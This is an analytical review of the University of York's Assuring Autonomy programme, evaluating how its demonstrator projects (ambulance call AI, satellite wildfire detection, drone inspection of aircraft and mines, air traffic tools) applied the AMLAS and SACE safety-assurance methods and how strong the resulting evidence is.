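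Preston, Sujan and Habli reviewed 22 of the programme's projects in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (2025) and found that only ASSIST had used a method for understanding the wider work system. This seems slightly unfair to SAM, which had also analysed how people work in intensive care.

The project made less progress on the later stages. According to York's project page, the team had started the safety case and come to understand the data it would need, but still had to adapt the software and test its performance. The project therefore offers some evidence on how to set requirements before using AMLAS, but very little on whether the rest of the method works.

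Access to data was an obstacle because assuring the tool meant sharing data from emergency calls, which contain sensitive information about people who may be unconscious or dying. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023), in *Information governance as a socio-technical process in the development of trustworthy healthcare AI*, described uncertainty among developers, health services and regulators about the legal basis for sharing such data. AMLAS specifies what the data should be like, but a team can complete that stage only if it can obtain the data lawfully.

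Corti had announced that the Welsh service would implement its software. The University of York's *More than research* later reported that the platform had "not yet been deployed" there, and that existing data-protection arrangements were insufficient for practical deployment. The university still counted ASSIST as a success because it had exposed these problems and brought the ambulance service together with specialists who could help with future AI projects, though neither reason shows whether the tool is safe.

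### ACTIONS: finding wildfires from orbit

The ACTIONS project was the most complete trial of AMLAS. Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow, developed a neural network to run on small satellites and detect wildfires. Existing satellite services can be slow to report fires. NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS) takes about three hours after a satellite has observed a fire, and in the worst case a fire could burn for around 51 hours before a report arrives.

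The ACTIONS design used eight satellites. Each would examine its own images and send a short text alert with a fire's location. The alert would be about 4,000 times smaller than the image, so the ground station could receive the warning before the images.

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) described the safety case in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*. The two hazards they identified were that emergency services might miss a fire or go to one that did not exist. They then set four requirements for the whole system and worked out what each meant for the neural network.

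| Requirement on the whole system | Requirement on the neural network |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Place no part of a fire 6 pixels (180 metres) or more outside its real boundary |
| Report a fire within three hours of its start | None, because this depends mainly on orbits and communications |
| Identify 95% of active fires in the satellite's images | Identify 95% of fires above a set intensity |
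| Give no more false alarms than FIRMS | Give no more than 52 false alarms a month |

The network also had to meet these standards across different land types, fire sizes, cloud levels and seasons. The team excluded deserts, the sea, very small fires and night-time.

The limit on false alarms is questionable. FIRMS gives about 52 false alarms a month across the United States, but ACTIONS applied that number to Oregon alone. A system could meet the requirement and still give far more false alarms for its area than the service it was supposed to match. An outsider can spot this problem because the team recorded its reasoning, as AMLAS requires.

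The developers trained the network on South American images from 2018. In their own test of 1,000 small images, the network missed eight fires and gave no false alarms. They counted a fire as detected if the overlap between the predicted and true areas was at least 30% of their combined area. They calculated the miss rate of 0.8% by dividing the eight misses by all 1,000 images. If only half of the images contained a fire, the rate would be 1.6%, still well within the requirement.

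People from another organisation then collected images for verification from places such as New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo. The network failed on every urban image and gave many false alarms. It also failed on one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong place, and the team could not explain why. Software had labelled the training images, and the developers knew that it might mistake intense heat in towns for fire, which could explain the urban failures.

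The developers' own tests had missed the fault, which is good evidence for AMLAS's rule that people outside the development team should choose the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues said the safety case should record urban areas as a limit on the network's use. That is an honest solution, but it excludes places where a fire can threaten many people.

The network had not yet flown, so the team tested deployment with real satellite images of Oregon in a simulator that included flight hardware. The team identified fires by looking at the images, in which fires appear bright blue, because FIRMS's satellites had passed over at different times and FIRMS could not provide the correct answers. The team judged the doubtful cases in three ways. The network made 921 detections.

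| How strictly the team judged doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generously | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately | 4 | 27 |
| Critically | 7 | 96 |

The network easily met the 95% requirement on all three counts. The false alarm results are less reassuring, because the total ranges from 0 to 96 depending on how a person interprets a shade of blue. Hawkins and colleagues said that the network had "marginally" missed the limit on the critical count, but 96 is nearly twice the limit of 52. The limit also applies to a whole month, and the paper's wording suggests that the 921 detections came from a single pass over Oregon. If so, two such passes would exceed the limit even on the moderate count.

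A simulator also cannot reproduce everything that might go wrong in orbit, such as gradual damage to the camera. Hawkins and colleagues planned to develop the deployment part of the safety case further as the system came closer to use. The team found the documents useful outside engineering, and the University of York reported that they helped build trust with customers and partners.

### How strong was the test?

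AMLAS helped to expose the missing dose rules in the AI Clinician and the wildfire network's failure in towns. An experienced safety engineer might have found both faults without it. None of the four projects built the same safety case by another method for comparison, so their results don't show how much AMLAS contributed.

The tests were also not very independent. York funded all four projects through the programme that had produced AMLAS. Jia and Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote AMLAS, helped write the AI Clinician paper, and Habli also helped write the SAFR review. Richard Hawkins and Chiara Picardi, who had worked on AMLAS too, wrote the wildfire paper with two Craft Prospect engineers. Their involvement probably helped the teams apply the method correctly, but the tests don't show how well a company would manage with only the published guidance.

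Some of the evidence had also helped to shape the method. The University of York described the SAFR workshops as a review of the draft AMLAS guidance. Comments on a draft can improve it, but they are weak evidence that the finished version works.

Deployment was the least thoroughly tested of AMLAS's six stages. The AI Clinician was a proof of concept, the Welsh service had not started using Corti's tool, and the wildfire network had run only in a simulator. SAFR's manufacturers had products in use or ready for use, but the review did not study those products in hospitals. Hawkins and colleagues planned to extend their safety case to cover updates and changes during operation, which SAFR had also found missing from AMLAS.

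## 2022 to 2026: drone inspection, the last projects and the reviews of the portfolio

Two of the demonstrator projects dealt with drone inspection. SAFEMUV, which studied the inspection of aircraft by teams of drones, ended before York published SACE, its method for assuring the safety of whole autonomous systems. The other project, ASUMI, studied drone inspection of a mine and took place late enough to use SACE.

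### SAFEMUV: two drones around an aircraft

Inspecting the outside of a large aircraft by hand is slow, and two drones could photograph both sides at once. Harbin, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Driven Simulation-Based Analysis for Multi-Robot Systems*, noted that a team of robots is more reliable because it has spare members, but is much harder to engineer than a single robot. The SAFEMUV project ran from July 2020 to December 2021, according to *Safe Airframe Inspection using Multiple UAVs (SAFEMUV)*, the project page of Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, a German partner. It aimed to develop a systematic way to test how such a team copes when something goes wrong, first in simulation, then in a laboratory and finally in real use.

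*SORA Methodology for Multi-UAS Airframe Inspections in an Airport* (2021) describes the team's risk assessment of a planned inspection at Luxembourg airport. SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, is a ten-step procedure that the European aviation regulator recommends for drone flights outside its standard categories. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground and the chance of hitting a crewed aircraft, then lowers each rating for precautions it can justify. Together, the ratings give a score from I to VI. The higher the score, the stronger the evidence the operator needs on 24 safety objectives, such as crew training and maintenance.

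Flying at an airport put the inspection in the highest of four classes of air risk. The researchers argued for lowering it by two classes, mainly because each drone would keep to its own side of the aircraft on a tether no longer than 30 metres. The drones would also fly at less than 3 metres per second, share their positions and stay in sight of a pilot and observers. The final score was II, which counts as low risk.

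That score does not measure whether the two drones will avoid each other, which was a large part of what SAFEMUV had set out to study. SORA's air-risk class covers collisions with crewed aircraft, so adding a second drone does not change it. The researchers assessed plans for flying one drone at a time and two together, and both came out as low risk. They asked for an extension of SORA to cover collisions between drones. To keep the risk low, they also had to divide up the airspace, add tethers and reduce the drones' autonomy, so the plan passed partly because it left out much of what is hard to assure.

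The team also built SAFEFuzz, a testing tool. Fuzzing means giving a program corrupted or badly timed input to see what breaks. The parts of a robot's software often exchange messages over shared channels, and SAFEFuzz uses those channels to interfere with simulated robots. A tester might hold back one drone's position reports for ten seconds and check whether the other drone comes too close.

Deciding where to interfere is hard because there are so many options. In a ten-minute mission, a fault that can start at any second and last from 1 to 60 seconds gives 36,000 possible tests on a single channel. SAFEMUV's *SAFEFuzz Infrastructure* describes an evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising tests and varies them to produce the next batch. One version of the tool searches for the dangerous time intervals and the other for the events that lead to a violation. The search finds faults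 efficiently, but it cannot show that none remain.

On the published evidence, the planned move from simulation to real flight did not get far. According to the University of York's *Safe Airframe Inspection using Multiple UAVs (SAFEMUV)*, the team had begun simulated experiments and was preparing a flight arena to repeat the interesting cases. The page gives no laboratory results.

### ASUMI: bringing a drone home from a mine

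Boulby, in north-east England, is a working polyhalite and salt mine that reaches 1.4 kilometres below ground. A drone could inspect newly blasted tunnels there before anybody goes in. But satellite positioning does not work underground, and a drone that loses its radio link cannot simply land and wait, because nobody could safely fetch it and in some mines a damaged battery could ignite methane or coal dust. ASUMI concentrated on a return-to-home function, which brings the drone back without a pilot.

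The University of York's *Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection (ASUMI)* set out a plan for several drones, with laboratory tests followed by analyses in Boulby mine, but the resulting safety case covered only one drone. The University of York's *Assuring the safe autonomy of drones in challenging frontiers* (2023) describes a seven-month challenge that ASUMI's researchers helped to organise and that produced much of the work. Thirty-four people took part in five teams, and each team designed a return-to-home function and a safety case for it. York built an artificial mine with four corridors, survey markers, wires and ventilation tubes, and scanned it to make a simulation. The teams visited Boulby to see the conditions and record laser scans.

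In their 2025 review, Preston and colleagues listed the analyses in Boulby and the safety requirements for several drones as completed work. However, their table copies the projects' own descriptions with the verbs changed to the past tense, so it is not independent evidence that the team carried out the whole plan.

Members of the winning team (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) published their work in *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*. The drone would fly for up to 15 minutes at a time through dark, dusty tunnels with uneven walls and occasional rock falls. They identified four hazards. The drone might fly too close to a person, fly into a wall or fixed object, go out of control, or leave the area closed to people. They concentrated on the second hazard.

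Their function records the pilot's commands and, if the link fails, carries out the opposite commands in reverse order. A drone that has flown past junctions A, B and C goes back past C, B and A. The route is longer than necessary, but it was clear of obstacles on the way out.

The obvious weakness is drift, because dust in the rotors or a draught can push the drone off course. A heading error of 3 degrees would put it about 5 metres off line after 100 metres. The main corridor is roughly 9 to 11 metres wide, so a drone that started in the middle would be at the wall. The team therefore wrote safety requirements for drift and new obstacles, and compared them with simulation results.

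| Safety requirement | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Nobody adds an object to the area during the flight | Met, because the simulation added none |
| Nobody deliberately moves an object during the flight | Uncertain, because the simulator sometimes moved objects unnaturally |
| The drone uses survey markers and other visible features to work out its position | Not observed |
| The drone detects objects in its path and changes course | Not observed |
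| If it cannot find a route, the drone goes to the nearest marker and hovers, then lands if the link does not return | Not observed |

The first two are rules for mine staff. The other three would protect a drifting drone, but the software did not yet carry them out. The fourth may also be hard to meet with the team's drone, whose camera is fixed facing forwards. If the drone flies backwards along its route, the camera points away from any new obstacle.

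The simulation was useful during design. It exposed a logic error that had stopped the drone from reversing its commands at all, and it showed drift, which confirmed that the drone needed a way to check its position. But it was weak evidence for a finished safety case. The simulated tunnel walls did not register collisions, although flying into a wall was the team's main concern. The same test could also give different results between runs, as had happened with the golf cart in TIGARS. Ryan and colleagues concluded that such simulations may provide only "limited assurance for a mature design".

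### Did ASUMI follow SACE?

In *ASUMI*, a summary for a workshop in June 2024, Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues wrote that their evidence showed the return-to-home function met its safety requirements "according to the SACE safety guidelines". Richard Hawkins, one of the colleagues, had also led the writing of SACE.

The published work supports a weaker claim, that ASUMI tried out a good part of SACE but did not test whether it can carry a system all the way to a complete safety case. Hodge and colleagues divided their safety case into hazard analysis, safety requirements, dependent failures (one fault that causes several), verification, and confirmation of functional safety. These five parts are closer to the older practice of guarding against faults in control systems than to SACE's eight stages. Ryan and colleagues do not cite SACE, but they cover much of the same ground when they define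 the operating context, identify hazardous situations, choose a way to stay safe and derive requirements. Their work falls short at SACE's last stage, verification.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) later identified the same gap in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a survey that compared 11 case studies. They gave ASUMI's open problem as "stronger evidence for operation under harsh underground conditions". The survey grew out of the June 2024 workshop, so it may describe the project as it stood then. The evidence would still be difficult to collect, because test flights interrupt a working mine and wear out equipment, and York's artificial mine had none of the heat or dust.

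### WIZARD: testing a tool before it exists

WIZARD dealt with software to help air traffic controllers. It used Wizard of Oz prototyping, in which a hidden person plays the part of the unfinished software while a controller works with what looks like a functioning tool. If controllers ignore the tool's advice or find it confusing, the designers learn this before they have paid for the real software.

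A progress note on York's ASUMI page clearly describes WIZARD instead. The researchers had interviewed controllers about how they work and turned the findings into requirements for a tool that detects aircraft on conflicting courses and suggests how to separate them. They had not yet built or tested the prototype. The method can show whether people understand and accept such a tool, but a human "wizard" makes human mistakes, so it gives little idea of how the eventual software would fail.

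### The 2022 impact evaluation

As these last projects got under way, independent consultants examined what the programme had changed. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, they used 13 in-depth case studies, interviews with team members, survey data from the programme's community and attendance at workshops. The programme published the results in December 2022 as its own report, the *AAIP Impact Report 2022*.

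The use of outside consultants makes the findings more credible than those of a purely internal review. But the consultants mostly interviewed and surveyed people close to the programme, so they would probably have missed any company that had read the AMLAS guidance and decided against it.

Outsiders can check some of the programme's effects. For example, NHS Digital's healthcare guidance for AMLAS gave manufacturers something new to consult. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that over 40 staff from 11 regulatory and standards organisations attended a workshop in December 2022 on the problems they shared in regulating AI. Their attendance shows only that regulators were interested, since it did not commit them to new rules.

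The programme's effect on standards is harder to measure. According to the Foundation's account of its partnership with the University of York, York's experts contributed to the draft of BS 30440, a British Standards Institution framework for checking AI products used in healthcare. The Institution was also a partner in SAFR, so lessons from a demonstrator project could have reached the standard. But the Foundation did not identify any requirement that came from York, and contributing to a draft can mean anything from writing a whole chapter to making a few comments.

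The evidence of the projects' effect on companies is mainly testimony. York, for example, reported that the wildfire safety documents helped to build trust with customers, and Lloyd's Register Foundation later called examples from the projects "instrumental in helping organisations make evidence-based decisions". Both statements may well be true, but neither is supported by an example of a decision that a company would have made differently without the projects.

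### The 2025 review of 22 projects

Preston and colleagues examined how far 22 projects had considered the work system around each technology. They looked for human-centred approaches, then considered where such an approach could have helped. In their view, developers of a human-centred system have to study how it will change the work around it, as well as make sure it meets a human need.

Only ASSIST, the ambulance project, had used a method for doing so, but many more projects had consulted people. ALMI, for example, surveyed medical staff, carers and possible users about a home robot, and the Bristol project on assistive robots surveyed the training that health workers would need.

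On safety itself, a minority of projects took a human-centred approach. TIGARS, SUCCESS and CSI:Cobot used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions and interactions as well as failed parts. Preston and colleagues counted this as a step in the right direction and criticised three other projects:

- MeSAPro gave its farm hazards severity scores, but it was unclear whether the team had considered the full system, so it could have missed some.
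- The AI Clinician team could have considered the work of the intensive-care unit at several stages of AMLAS.
- SafeSCAD called its driver-prediction framework "human-centred", though it dealt mainly with how one driver interacts with the car.

The point about MeSAPro is persuasive. The team's distance rules cover a person who walks up to the robot, but a supervisor who is behind schedule might send a whole crew into the next row while the ultraviolet lamps are on. An analysis of the farm's working day could reveal that hazard, which a list of the robot's faults would probably omit. The criticism of the AI Clinician is fair for the AMLAS work, but the review omits the team's later study of doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit.

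The review has weaknesses. All three authors worked at York and judged the projects after the fact. Sujan had worked on ASSIST, the review's example project, and Habli on AMLAS. The review cites York's web pages as its sources for the projects, so it could have missed a team's study of its work system if the page left it out. The finding about ASSIST also depends on a narrow definition. According to the review itself, TIGARS had used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, as SAM did in intensive care. Nobody repeated a project with a human-centred method, so the review can only suggest that teams missed hazards.

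### Why the totals differ

The successor centre later published a compilation covering all 26 projects. It was out by November 2024, when UCL published *Our ALADDIN demonstrator project was featured in the Lloyd's Register Foundation newsletter!* (2024). The review left out four projects that appear on the University of York's full list, all in health and social care: Human factors in AI, Autonomous incidents, TEA-DH and Human-Centred Explainability.

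Preston and colleagues did not explain the omission, and wrote as if the programme had supported only 22 projects. They described the 22 as projects that developed AI-related, robotic or autonomous technologies. The missing four seem from their titles to have worked on methods and guidance instead, which is probably why they were left out. This does not fully explain the omission, because the 22 include a legal study of shipping.

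Leaving out the Human factors in AI project and the one on human-centred explanations may have affected the result. With them included, the portfolio would probably have looked somewhat more focused on people. Human factors in AI led to a white paper from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, the professional body for people who study how humans and systems work together.

### The Centre for Assuring Autonomy

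The programme's successor is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10m partnership between the same two funders. The Foundation reports that its grant for 2017 to 2028, which covers both the programme and the Centre, is worth £13.9m.

The clearest follow-on from the drone work is SCALOFT, a testing method developed for a simulated mine drone (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025, *SCALOFT*). The researchers designed it to help answer the question in SACE of whether a system's tests cover the situations the system may meet. It starts with five yes-or-no factors: darkness, a person nearby, an obstacle, a waypoint close to a wall, and a corner to turn. These combine into 32 situations (Proma, 2025, *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing*). The program picks situations at random, runs the drone through them and records any crash or any failure to slow down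 near a person.

The researchers planted three faults to test SCALOFT: late recognition of a person, a false collision alarm and a tendency to overshoot the destination. It caught the resulting safety violation each time. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three faults, all chosen by the researchers, so it provides little evidence that SCALOFT would catch faults they had not thought of.

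Random tests can also leave many situations uncovered. If the program can pick the same situation twice, 32 tests would cover only about 20 of the 32 situations on average. Five more factors would raise the number of situations to 1,024. Proma planned a measure of how evenly the tests are spread, but had not yet implemented it.

The Centre's human-centred work could change York's guidance more substantially. Preston and colleagues planned an assurance framework that would fit alongside AMLAS and SACE and cover the work system. In 2025 they were still preparing its initial requirements, and they planned to follow this with focus groups and other work to reach agreement among experts.

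None of these results is a system in regular use. When the Foundation announced the compilation of 26 projects, it mentioned their influence on safety thinking and on organisations' decisions, but no product or machine that had entered service as a result. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* likewise describes the programme's impact on policy, safety processes for developers and public awareness.
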